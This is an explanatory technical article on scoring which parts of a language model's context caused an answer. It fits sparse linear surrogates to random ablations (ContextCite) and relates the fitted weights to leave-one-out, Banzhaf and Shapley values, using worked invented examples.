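# Scoring Context Sources by Fitting Surrogate Models to Random Ablations

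## What is being measured when sources are removed

Context attribution aims to identify which parts of a language model's input caused it to give a particular answer. The input might contain a news article, search results or a contract, and the answer may depend on two sentences of it, or on none. One family of methods removes random parts of the input, records how probable the original answer still is, and fits a simple predictive model to those records.

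Take a small invented case. A user gives a model six sentences about a town library:

1. The Harrow Street library closed after a flood in March 2019.
2. Repairs cost the town £2.1 million.
3. The main hall reopened in September 2021.
4. The children's wing stayed shut until the following spring.
5. The building dates from 1908.
6. Local schools now bring a class every week.

The user asks when the children's wing reopened, and the model answers spring 2022. A human reader would get this answer by combining sentences 3 and 4. The model might have done the same, or it might have learned the date in training and ignored the page. Changing the context and observing what happens to the answer might show which occurred, while reading the answer more closely will not.

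Each sentence here is a source, a unit of the context that can be kept or removed. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which posed the problem of context attribution under that name, also mostly uses sentences, though its definition allows documents, paragraphs or single words. Real contexts have many more than six sources. In the paper's datasets, a news article averages about 32 sentences and a Wikipedia article about 166, with one running to 872.

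A mask v lists which sources stay: one entry per source, 1 for kept and 0 for removed, so (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) drops sentence 3. With d sources there are 2^d masks, which is 64 for the library and more than 10^49 for the average Wikipedia article. An ablation is one run of the model with some sources removed from the context. In ContextCite this means joining up the sentences that remain and leaving the question as it was. (Putting a placeholder where each missing sentence stood would be another option, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat the choice as a matter of design.)

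### Scoring an answer the model has already given

The methods hold the original answer fixed and measure the probability that the model would produce exactly that text from the changed context. Generating a new answer from the shortened context and comparing it with the original would be awkward, because the two may differ only in wording and somebody would have to judge whether the answer really changed. The comparison would also miss a large drop in the model's confidence if the words stayed the same.

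A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. To score the old answer, one feeds in the ablated context, the question and the answer itself, and reads off the probability the model gave to each token that the answer actually contains. The probability of the whole response is the product of these:

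f(v) = P(r₁ | context under v, question) × P(r₂ | context under v, question, r₁) × … × P(r_m | context under v, question, r₁, …, r_{m−1})

Here r₁ to r_m are the tokens of the original response. Because they are all known in advance, the model can process them together in a single forward pass (one run of the network over the text), whereas writing a new answer takes a step for every token. An ablation therefore takes fairly little compute. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so it can't be used with a service that returns only text. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes this requirement for ContextCite and ran it on a local machine for that reason.

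Products of probabilities shrink quickly. An answer of 40 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.015. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and keeps the numbers manageable. Several methods use this log-probability without further adjustment. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives the log-probability of the fixed response as its example of a measurement. The bandit paper averages the log-likelihood instead.

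ContextCite uses the logit:

g(v) = log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) )

The logit suits the later fitting step because a model that adds up weights can easily predict 1.3 or −0.2, which are not valid probabilities. The logit can be any real number, so any prediction is valid. For a long answer with a tiny probability, the logit and the log probability are nearly equal, because 1 − f(v) is close to 1. They differ much more when the model is almost certain. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the log probability by about 0.009 and the logit by 2.3. The number recorded for an ablation is its response score, which from here on means the logit unless stated otherwise.

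When someone cares about only one claim in a long answer, the score covers only the tokens of that claim, and the earlier part of the answer is left in place as if the model had just written it. As a result, the test can miss a source in the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response stating that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The context contains the birth year, but a test of the second statement may find no source, because the birth year remains in the preceding sentence of the response no matter how much of the context one deletes.

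### What caused the answer and what supports it

"Attribution" has had two meanings in machine learning, and the difference affects how to read these scores. Researchers in language processing used the word for finding a source that supports an output, while researchers in explainability used it for finding the training examples that influenced the output. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguished the two uses, naming the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later applied the contributive sense to context instead of training data.

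A corroborative check compares the answer with the source, without using the model that wrote the answer. One of the simplest checks that Worledge and colleagues describe returns 1 if the words of the answer appear verbatim in the source and 0 if they do not, whether a model or a person wrote the answer. A contributive score depends on the model, so the same source can have quite different scores for two models that give identical answers from identical contexts.

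Suppose the model had answered that the children's wing reopened in spring 2020, because it took "the following spring" in sentence 4 to mean the spring after the flood of March 2019 rather than the spring after the main hall reopened. No sentence in the context supports this answer, so a corroborative method would return nothing. But deleting either sentence 4 or sentence 1 would presumably make the answer much less probable, so both would get high contributive scores. The score for sentence 1 would help someone debug the mistake by showing where the wrong year came from. Cohen-Wang and colleagues base much of their case for contributive attribution on misreadings like this.

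Conversely, a sentence can state the answer outright and still score close to zero, because the model learned the fact in training and removing the sentence barely changes the probability of the response. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by training three models further on material that also appeared in the contexts. Scores shifted downwards for the three attribution methods, including ContextCite, that score a source using the probability of the response. The fourth method they tried, TokenShapley, uses the model's internal activations instead, and its scores changed only a little.

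### One removal at a time

The most direct way to get a contributive score is to remove each source in turn from the full context and see how far the response score falls. This is the leave-one-out score:

leave-one-out score of source i = g(all sources kept) − g(all kept except i)

It takes one run for the full context and one for each source. As an answer to its own question it is exact, which is why Liaw and colleagues take the set of all single removals as the thing to estimate and look for ways of getting it with fewer runs. The trouble is partly cost (872 sentences, 872 extra runs) and partly that the question is narrow. Some made-up figures for the library show this:

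| Sentences removed | Probability of the answer | Response score (logit) | Fall from the full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 1.39 | – |
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −2.94 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −2.75 | 4.14 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.02 | −3.89 | 5.28 |

The single removals separate sentences 3 and 4 from sentence 5 well, but they do not predict the last row. The two large scores add up to 8.47, yet removing both sentences produces a drop of only 5.28, because removing either one already causes most of it. Single removals can also underestimate a joint effect. If a seventh sentence repeated the answer in other words, removing any one sentence might change very little, and every leave-one-out score would be small even though the answer came from the page. Leave-one-out uses only the d masks that each remove a single source, and the results can be different under other masks.

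Deletion is also a flawed way to measure a source's effect because removing one sentence can change the meaning of another. Without sentence 3, "the following spring" in sentence 4 seems to refer to the spring after the flood, so the fall of 4.33 reflects both the loss of sentence 3 and the changed meaning of sentence 4. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with pronouns, where deleting the sentence that names Charlie makes a later "he" refer to John.

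### Predicting the removals nobody has run

For the library, one could run all 64 ablations and look up any combination. An ordinary article has too many combinations for that. Instead, one can run a limited number n of randomly chosen ablations and use them to fit a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the complicated one by predicting the response score for any mask. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) frames this as ordinary supervised learning. The masks are the training inputs, the measured outputs are the labels, and one can test the surrogate on fresh masks.

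The simplest surrogate is linear. It has a constant and one weight per source, and it predicts the response score by adding up the weights of the sources that a mask keeps:

ĝ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The surrogate's weights then serve as the sources' scores. Dropping a random half of the context in each run gives more information than removing one source at a time, because each result bears on every source rather than just one. A single such run can't be interpreted on its own, but a regression over many of them can separate the sources' effects. How far the scores can be trusted depends on how well the surrogate predicts ablations that were not used to fit it.

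*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes words from a text or greys out patches of an image, records a classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model with only a few non-zero weights, giving the most weight to ablations closest to the original input. In one example, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) noted that LIME weighted the ablations heuristically, and introduced Kernel SHAP, which uses the one weighting that makes the regression return Shapley values, a method of dividing credit from game theory. Ilyas and colleagues applied the approach to training data instead of inputs. Their masks determine which examples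 a network is trained on, so every ablation requires training a new network from scratch. For one standard set of 50,000 training images, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the set, and a linear surrogate's predictions correlated at above 0.99 with the expected outputs on new subsets. In 2024, ContextCite applied the method to inputs again, this time for generated text, where an ablation requires a forward pass instead of a training run.

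A linear surrogate fit well in one example from that paper. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, about the weather in Antarctica, with a context of 98 sentences. They fitted the surrogate to 32 ablations, about a third of the number leave-one-out would have needed. When they plotted predicted against measured scores for random masks, the points fell into four clusters, one for each way of keeping or dropping two particular sentences. The other 96 sentences hardly affected the score. Removing both important sentences lowered the score by roughly the sum of the drops from removing each alone, which is the only pattern a linear surrogate can represent. The library figures don't follow that pattern, so no choice of weights would make a linear surrogate match all five rows of the table.

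## Fitting a sparse linear surrogate, step by step

To build the surrogate for the Antarctica question, Cohen-Wang and colleagues split the context, drew random masks, scored the response under each mask, and fit a sparse linear regression to the scores. They chose each step to suit a language model and its context, but several steps could reasonably have been done differently.

### Choosing the sources

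Cohen-Wang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf tool to split the text into sentences. Whole documents would give fewer sources and a cruder answer, while single words would give a finer answer that is harder to estimate. They tried words on DROP, a benchmark of questions that require some reasoning over a paragraph, with 1,000 examples and the model Llama-3-8B. The results could be very precise. In an answer that listed field goals from a football match, the top-scoring word was the number "26" from the phrase "26-yard field goal". Word scores matched or beat the simpler methods they tried, but were worse than sentence scores at predicting how random removals would change the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, though the experiment doesn't show which matters more. An answer may depend on many words at once, which doesn't suit a sparse fit, since it assumes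 that only a few sources matter. Words also depend on their neighbours more than sentences do, so it is less plausible to add up their separate effects.

In Hotpot QA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one document, every document has a title as well as sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the title as long as at least one sentence of its document remains. The title therefore has no score of its own, and its effect appears only when a mask removes the whole document, which makes the set-up slightly non-additive.

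### Drawing the masks and removing the text

Each of the d sources stays with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so all 2^d masks are equally likely. In a context of 98 sentences, almost every mask keeps between 39 and 59 of them. The surrogate therefore learns how the model behaves with about half the context missing, and its training data includes almost no masks close to the full context from which the model generated the response.

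Cohen-Wang and colleagues weight all masks equally, whereas LIME favours ablations close to the original input. They chose equal weights because they found that one linear model often predicts well across the whole range. Coin-flip masks also make the regression easier, since the columns for different sources are correlated only by chance. In their comparison, uniform weighting was better than Kernel SHAP's weighting at finding the sources whose removal hurt the response most. Equal weighting has a drawback when an answer needs two sentences together, because only a quarter of the masks keep both.

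The next choice is how to remove a source. Deleting it leaves an ordinary, shorter text, so deletion works with any model that returns token probabilities, but it also puts sentences next to each other that were not adjacent in the original. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead keeps the text intact and blocks the model's attention to the source's tokens. Attention is the mechanism through which the model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Blocking it keeps every remaining token in its place but requires access to the model's internals. Neither approach solves the pronoun problem, because the model can no longer use the sentence that names Charlie.

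### From token probabilities to response scores

Besides making every prediction valid, the logit makes the additive model less wrong in the library example, though the model still overstates the combined effect of removing two sentences. Removing sentence 3 lowers the probability by 0.75 and removing sentence 4 lowers it by 0.74. These drops add up to 1.49, nearly twice the 0.78 drop from removing both. On the logit scale, the individual drops add up to 8.47, about 1.6 times the true drop of 5.28.

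The logit also counts changes that make no practical difference. A drop in probability from 0.05 to 0.02 is 0.95 logits, about the same as a drop from 0.80 to 0.61. A user who only cares whether the model would still give this answer might consider the first drop irrelevant, but both count about equally in the regression.

A response often contains several statements, and all of them can share one set of ablations. Suppose the model had answered the library question with two sentences, one about the children's wing and one about the age of the building. Each forward pass gives a probability for every token in both sentences, and so a separate response score for each sentence. With 32 masks, this takes 32 forward passes, followed by two regressions that use the same masks but different scores. The regressions take almost no compute. In the software package that Cohen-Wang and colleagues released,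 the user gives the start and end positions of a phrase in the response and gets back scores for that phrase.

### The LASSO objective and what a penalty of 0.01 does

With more sources than ablations, ordinary least squares breaks down, because infinitely many sets of weights fit the recorded scores perfectly. LASSO deals with this by charging for the size of the weights. In the form that scikit-learn's *Lasso* documentation gives, with the constant b written out, it finds the b and w that minimise

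(1/(2n)) × Σₖ ( g(vₖ) − b − Σᵢ wᵢvₖᵢ )² + α × Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where k runs over the n ablations, i runs over the d sources, and vₖᵢ is 1 if mask k keeps source i. The first part is the prediction error, and the second is the penalty. The constant b escapes the penalty.

Penalising makes sense because most sources don't matter to a given statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by removing sources one at a time and counting those whose removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. The count was usually small, even for long contexts. (This check can undercount, because if two sentences give the same fact, removing either one changes little.) They also compared LASSO with ordinary least squares on news summaries and on questions about Wikipedia articles, measuring the error on ablations used in neither fit. LASSO needed far fewer ablations to reach an accurate fit.

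They set α to 0.01 in every experiment. We can interpret this value in an ideal case where each source appears in exactly half of the masks and no two mask columns are correlated. Each column is then half zeros and half ones, so its mean is 1/2, every entry lies 1/2 from the mean, and the variance is 1/4.

Without a penalty, the best weight for source i in this ideal case is simple. It is the average response score of the masks that keep the source minus the average of the masks that remove it. Call this ŵᵢ. Moving the weight away from ŵᵢ to some other value wᵢ adds half the variance times the squared distance to the prediction error, and no other source's weight affects that amount. LASSO therefore solves a separate small problem for each source, minimising

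(1/8)(wᵢ − ŵᵢ)² + α|wᵢ|

For a positive weight, the slope of this expression is (wᵢ − ŵᵢ)/4 + α, which reaches zero at wᵢ = ŵᵢ − 4α. If ŵᵢ is positive but smaller than 4α, the slope is already positive at wᵢ = 0, so the minimum is at zero. The same holds for negative weights with the signs reversed. A penalty of α = 0.01 therefore moves each weight 0.04 logits towards zero and removes any weight smaller than 0.04 in magnitude.

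A threshold of 0.04 logits is very small, equivalent to moving a probability from 0.50 to 0.51. Leaving α unset gives scikit-learn's default of 1, which raises the threshold to 4 logits, enough to erase many real effects. The 0.04 figure also assumes that the masks enter the regression as zeros and ones. Rescaling each column to a variance of 1, as is common in regression, halves the threshold to 0.02. Dividing the response score by the number of tokens raises the threshold on the total score. For a 40-token statement, 0.04 on the average equals 1.6 on the total.

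Real masks are random, so a small set of them falls short of the ideal case. Among 32 coin-flip masks, two unrelated columns typically have a correlation of about 0.18, positive or negative. If one sentence has a true weight of 8, an irrelevant sentence will often seem to have an effect of about 1.4 just because it tended to be present (or absent) along with the important one. A threshold of 0.04 applied to each source separately would not remove this false effect. LASSO helps because it fits all the weights jointly. Once the important sentence has its weight, there is little left for the irrelevant one to explain, and the penalty discourages splitting the credit between them.

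### A fit by hand

Three sources have only eight possible masks, so a three-source version of the library example can meet the ideal conditions exactly. Sentences 1, 2 and 6 stay in the context throughout, and the masks vary sentence 3 (the main hall reopened in September 2021), sentence 4 (the children's wing stayed shut until the following spring) and sentence 5 (the building dates from 1908). All eight response scores below are invented, and five of them come from the earlier table.

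| Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Sentence 5 | Response score | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.39 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −2.75 | −1.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.71 | −1.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2.94 | −2.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2.97 | −2.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −3.89 | −4.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.90 | −4.64 |

The four masks that keep sentence 3 have an average score of −0.700, and the four that remove it average −3.425. The difference, 2.725, is the sentence's weight before the penalty. For sentence 4 the averages are −0.8125 and −3.3125, a difference of 2.5. For sentence 5 they are −2.0475 and −2.0775, a difference of 0.03.

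The penalty then shrinks each weight by 0.04, leaving 2.685 for sentence 3 and 2.46 for sentence 4. Sentence 5 falls below the threshold, so its weight is exactly zero. The constant b must make the average prediction equal the average score, which is −2.0625. Each source is present half the time, so b = −2.0625 − (2.685 + 2.46)/2 = −4.635. Adding the weights of the sentences kept gives the last column.

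The surrogate ranks the sources correctly, since two sentences matter about equally and the third doesn't matter. But it describes the model poorly. Its predictions are off by between 0.7 and 0.9 on every row, too low when both of the sentences that matter are present or both are gone, and too high when only one is present. More ablations would not help, because the fit already uses every possible one.

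The weights are also well below the leave-one-out scores of 4.33 and 4.14. Removing sentence 3 causes a drop of more than 4 logits when sentence 4 is present, but only a little over 1 when sentence 4 is already gone. The regression weight for sentence 3 falls between these two values.

### Reading the weights

Each weight is in logits, and its size depends heavily on the statement. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a summary of a news story about an arrest at an online betting firm, the highest sentence score is 34.3. In another, where the model names the political party of the Australian politician Sir Robert Askin, the highest is 0.039. A long statement has many tokens whose probabilities can all fall together, so its logit can fall much further. One can rank the sources of a single statement by their weights, but a weight of 5 for one statement and 10 for another doesn't mean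 that the second depends twice as much on its source.

The Askin result is effectively an empty list of sources. The model may have known the answer from training, or the article, a biography, may have mentioned the party so often that removing half its sentences never removed the information. The weights look the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes another experiment, such as deleting the whole article.

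A negative weight means that the response was more probable, on average, when the source was missing, as you would expect for a sentence that points towards a different answer.

### The 2024 benchmark and later runs

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA has questions about a whole Wikipedia article, Hotpot QA has questions whose relevant documents are mixed with distractors, and CNN DailyMail has news articles to summarise. The researchers scored each sentence of a response separately, with 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations.

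They compared the fitted weights with four alternatives:

- leave-one-out scores;
- the average attention that the model paid to each source while producing the statement;
- the size of the gradient, meaning how sharply the statement's log-probability responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each source's tokens;
- the similarity in meaning between source and statement, as judged by a separate text-comparison model.

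One test removed the one, three or five top-scoring sources and measured how far the statement's log-probability fell. The other, the linear datamodeling score, checked whether the summed scores of the remaining sources ranked random ablations correctly. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four alternatives, and more ablations could improve it further. Leave-one-out needs a run for every source, or about 166 for an average TyDi QA article. It is optimal by definition when only one source is removed, so that test only shows how close a method with fewer runs can come to it. Attention came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini, so it is hard to rely on for an untested model.

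The paper's appendices extend the comparison to Mistral-7B and to MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions, with the same outcome. ContextCite also did better in a smaller run on Llama-3-70B, with two datasets and 32 ablations.

Two features of the benchmark limit what it can show. Every context had to fit into Llama-3-8B's 8,192-token window, with 512 tokens reserved for the response. Both tests also judge scores by how well they predict the effects of deletions, which ContextCite is fitted to do and which attention, gradients and text similarity were never designed to do. The comparison shows that these three signals, which take less compute, are poor substitutes for deletion, but it can't show that deletion is the right measure of what a model used.

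Most re-runs on newer models come from the same circle of researchers. In their 2025 paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They kept the logit, the uniform masks and the penalty of 0.01, and used 400 examples from each dataset. By then the fitted surrogate was the benchmark, and their new method, which learns which parts of the attention mechanism to rely on, performed about as well as a surrogate fitted to a substantial number of ablations. Plain average attention again did poorly on the Phi model. *SelfCite* (2025) uses the same steps to obtain citations.

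Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), an independent group at Brown University and Microsoft, tried the method in *Tokengeist* as one way of tracing statements in long conversations. They did not repeat the 2024 benchmark, so the claim that 32 ablations beat the alternatives still rests mainly on tests by the group that made it.

Benchmark averages don't measure how good any single fit is. Liaw and colleagues object that surrogate methods have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern models and can fail when parts of the context interact nonlinearly. The library fit is a small example of this problem.

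### Statements that follow from earlier statements

When a later sentence of the response relies on an earlier one, removing the original source can have little effect on the later sentence's score. In the case of the man born in 1990, the score for the statement that he is 34 barely changes under any mask, so every weight ends up near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this among the method's failure modes and call the statement's link to the context indirect.

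The result can also be partial, which makes it easier to misread. Suppose the library answer were longer: "The main hall reopened in September 2021. The children's wing followed in spring 2022." For the second statement, sentence 4 of the context would presumably keep a high weight, since only it mentions the following spring. Sentence 3 would lose most of its weight, because the response has just repeated its date. A reader who saw only these scores would conclude that the model hardly used sentence 3. Scoring the first statement too would correct this without new ablations.

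The problem is common with models that reason in writing before they answer, because the final answer often just condenses the reasoning. For the DeepSeek model, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences of its written reasoning as sources, along with the sentences of the context. This identifies the reasoning step the answer depended on, but finding what that step depended on takes another round of attribution.

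Tang and colleagues automated these further rounds for conversations in which a model calls outside tools over many turns. In their example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim rests on an eligibility decision that the assistant wrote four turns earlier, based on the customer's stated health reason and an insurance field in a booking record it had looked up. A single round of attribution gave the highest score to a message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance, and missed the customer's health reason. Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse.

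Their remedy starts from the claim and scores all the earlier turns. It keeps the three highest-scoring turns and treats any that the assistant wrote as new statements to explain from what came before them. The search stops when it reaches something from the user or the system prompt. When it reaches a tool's output, it continues from the turn in which the assistant called that tool. Any attribution method can do the scoring, and they tried five, including ContextCite.

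The tests covered 3,970 statements from 685 conversations. Across four open-weight models, a single round found between 11% and 38% of the original sources, and the repeated search found between 82% and 94%. Repeating the search improved every scoring method on every model and dataset. With ContextCite, though, it takes many model runs, because each turn to be explained has a different context and needs its own ablations. Even at 32 ablations per turn, following a chain through ten turns takes 320 runs.

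The percentages measure agreement with reference maps, produced by language models, of which turn drew on which. Human reviewers checked 100 of the maps in an early version and later settled the roughly 1% of cases where the models disagreed most. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations in the larger of the two datasets, but a different, open-weight model did the attributing. The scores for that dataset show which earlier turns the text's probability depends on under the open-weight model, and GPT-4.1 may have relied on other turns when writing it.

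## What the fitted weights estimate: Banzhaf, Shapley and leave-one-out

In the library example, sentence 3 had a weight of 2.725 before the penalty and a leave-one-out score of 4.33. Both numbers are correct, but they answer different questions. The sentence has four separate effects, one for each combination of the other two sentences:

| Other sentences kept | Score without sentence 3 | Score with sentence 3 | Effect of sentence 3 |
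|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3.90 | −2.71 | 1.19 |
| 5 | −3.89 | −2.75 | 1.14 |
| 4 | −2.97 | 1.27 | 4.24 |
| 4 and 5 | −2.94 | 1.39 | 4.33 |

Each entry in the last column is a marginal effect, g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S), where i is the source being scored, S is the set of other sources kept, and g(S) is the response score when the context contains only S. With d sources, each source has 2^(d−1) marginal effects, which have to be combined into a single score for that source. Leave-one-out uses only the last row. The plain average of all four rows is 2.725, the same as the regression weight, and the two are equal for any response score.

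### Two averages from game theory

Game theorists had the same problem with players instead of sentences. They describe a game by the worth of every possible group, and want one number for each player. The Shapley value, introduced in 1953, divides the worth of the whole group among its members. The Banzhaf value comes from 1965 work on voting, and measures a voter's power as the chance that their support turns a losing group into a winning one. Courts have used it in constitutional cases, according to Hammer and Holzman's *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992).

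For a context, the sources are the players and the response score is the worth of a group. The Banzhaf value of source i is the plain average of its marginal effects:

Banzhaf(i) = (1 / 2^(d−1)) × Σ_S [ g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S) ]

where S runs over all subsets of the other sources. The Shapley value uses the same marginal effects with unequal weights:

Shapley(i) = Σ_S ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × [ g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S) ]

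where |S| is the number of sources in S. These weights come from starting with an empty context and adding the sources one at a time in a random order. Source i's contribution is the change in the response score at the moment it joins, and the fraction is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The Shapley value gives every size of S the same total weight, 1/d, because source i is equally likely to take any position in a random order. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, so in a long context nearly all the weight falls on subsets that contain about half the sources. For sentence 3, the Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 from the top row of the table to the bottom, and the Shapley value is 2.737.

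### Why least squares returns the Banzhaf value

Coin-flip masks are all equally likely, so with enough ablations an unpenalised fit approaches the linear surrogate with the smallest mean squared error over all masks. Hammer and Holzman showed that this surrogate's weights are average marginal effects. The proof takes four steps and uses the residual g(v) − ĝ(v) for each mask v.

1. At the best fit, no small change to the constant b can reduce the error, so the residuals average zero over all masks.
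2. Changing wᵢ alters the predictions only for masks that keep source i, so the residuals must also average zero over those masks. It follows that they average zero over the masks that remove source i.
3. The surrogate and the model therefore have the same mean score over the masks that keep i, and the same mean score over the masks that remove it. The surrogate's two means differ by exactly wᵢ, since every other source appears in half the masks of each group. So wᵢ is the mean score with source i minus the mean score without it.
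4. Each mask that keeps i has a partner that differs only in removing i. The difference within a pair is a marginal effect, and there are 2^(d−1) pairs, so the difference between the two means is the average marginal effect, which is the Banzhaf value.

Hammer and Holzman's 1992 theorem covers every real-valued function of a mask, so it applies to response scores, which can be any number and which a source can lower. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) proves the same identity with matrix algebra, but describes the 1992 result as covering only functions that take the values 0 and 1 and never fall when a player joins. That restriction applies only to the corollary about voting in which Hammer and Holzman mention Banzhaf's index. Hammer and Holzman also point out that engineers working on switching circuits had found equivalent coefficients in the 1960s.

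### An example with a three-way interaction

Suppose three sources have the response score

g = 2v₁ + 6v₁v₂v₃

Source 1 adds 2 logits whenever it is present, and another 6 are added only when all three sources are present. The score is therefore 8 when all three are kept, 2 for any other mask that keeps source 1, and 0 for any mask that drops source 1.

| Source | Effect with no others | Effect with one other (two cases) | Effect with both others | Banzhaf | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
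|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2, 2 | 8 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0, 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Sum | | | | 6.5 | 8 | 20 |

For source 1, the Banzhaf value is (2 + 2 + 2 + 8)/4 = 3.5. The Shapley value averages over the six orders in which the sources could arrive. Source 1 adds 8 in the two orders where it comes last and 2 in the other four, so its Shapley value is (2 × 8 + 4 × 2)/6 = 4. Source 2 adds 6 if it comes last and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value is (2 × 6)/6 = 2. Its Banzhaf value is 6/4 = 1.5. Source 3 has the same values as source 2.

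The full context scores 8 higher than the empty one, and only the Shapley values add up to 8. Shapley values always add up to the total change because the contributions in any single order are successive steps from the empty context to the full one. The leave-one-out scores count the joint 6 logits three times, because removing any one of the three sources loses them. The Banzhaf values add up to 6.5, which is 1.5 too low. Multiplying them all by 8/6.5 would fix the total but would not produce Shapley values, since the ratio of source 1 to source 2 would still be 7 to 3 instead of 2 to 1.

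This example also shows when the Banzhaf and Shapley values differ. Any function of a mask can be written as a sum of products like the two above, and all three scores can be worked out one product at a time and then added. Take a product of k different sources with coefficient a. For any one of those sources:

- the leave-one-out score gets a, because removing that source from the full context destroys the whole product;
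- the Banzhaf value gets a/2^(k−1), because the source has an effect only if coin flips keep the other k − 1;
- the Shapley value gets a/k, because the source has an effect only if it arrives last of the k, and each of them is equally likely to do so.

Because 2^(k−1) equals k for k = 1 and k = 2, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical whenever no interaction involves more than two sources. At k = 3 the Banzhaf share is 1/4 and the Shapley share is 1/3, and at k = 5 they are 1/16 and 1/5. In the library example, nearly all of the interaction is between sentences 3 and 4. The three-way term has a coefficient of only 0.14, so each sentence's Shapley value exceeds its Banzhaf value by 0.14/12, or about 0.012.

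### How the penalty and the sample move the estimate

The Banzhaf identity holds for a fit to all the masks without a penalty. ContextCite uses LASSO on a small sample of masks, and the sampling and the penalty each change the result.

When the fit uses every mask, the penalty's shift of 0.04 logits only lowers the example's weights to 3.46, 1.46 and 1.46.

Sampling error matters more than the penalty. The best linear surrogate for the example is −1.5 + 3.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + 1.5v₃, which has a root-mean-square error of 1.5 logits. With n coin-flip masks and no penalty, the standard error of each weight is roughly twice that error divided by √n. For 32 masks this is about 0.53 logits, more than ten times the effect of the penalty, so an estimate of 1.0 or 2.0 for source 2, whose true value is 1.5, would not be unusual.

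All of this noise comes from the interaction between sources, not from the language model, which returns the same probability every time for the same text. If g were exactly additive, the residuals would all be zero, and fitting to any set of masks varied enough to separate the sources would recover the exact weights. Liu and colleagues prove error bounds that depend in the same way on how far the function is from additive.

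Regression estimates from small samples are slightly biased as well as noisy. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, remove the bias by splitting the sample in two. They fit a surrogate to one part and compute the surrogate's own Shapley or Banzhaf values, then use its errors on the other part to estimate a correction to those values. They then swap the parts, repeat the process and average the results.

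### The Shapley kernel

The same linear surrogate can return Shapley values if the regression weights the masks differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the weighting that Kernel SHAP uses:

π(v) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, |v|) × |v| × (d − |v|) )

Here |v| is the number of sources the mask keeps, and C(d, |v|) is the number of masks that keep that many. The denominator is zero for the empty and full contexts, so those two masks have infinite weight and the surrogate must match their scores exactly. The constant b is then the score of the empty context, and the fitted weights of the sources must sum to g(all) − g(none). The other masks determine how that total is divided among the sources.

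To see why the shares are Shapley values, move a small amount of weight from source j to source i. The total stays the same, and the predictions change only for masks that keep exactly one of the two. At the best fit this move can't reduce the error, and working through the condition gives

wᵢ − wⱼ = weighted average over T of [ g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T ∪ {j}) ]

where T runs over subsets of the remaining d − 2 sources, and each T has the kernel weight for a mask that keeps |T| + 1 sources. Now subtract the formula for Shapley(j) from the formula for Shapley(i). The result is a weighted average of the same differences, in which T has the weight |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!. The kernel weight is this quantity multiplied by (d − 1)/d, which is the same for every T and so cancels from the average. Any two fitted weights therefore differ by exactly as much as the two Shapley values. Since the fitted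 weights and the Shapley values also have the same total, they must be equal.

Hammer and Holzman found that if the weights must add up to the right total and all other masks count equally, every Banzhaf value moves by the same amount. In the three-source example the shortfall is 1.5, so each value rises by 0.5. This gives the Shapley values of 4, 2 and 2, because with three sources the kernel also gives the six intermediate masks equal weight. The results differ if we add a fourth source that does nothing. Equal weighting then spreads the shortfall over four sources and gives 3.875, 1.875, 1.875 and 0.375, so the irrelevant source gets a positive score. With the kernel, the values are 4, 2, 2 and 0.

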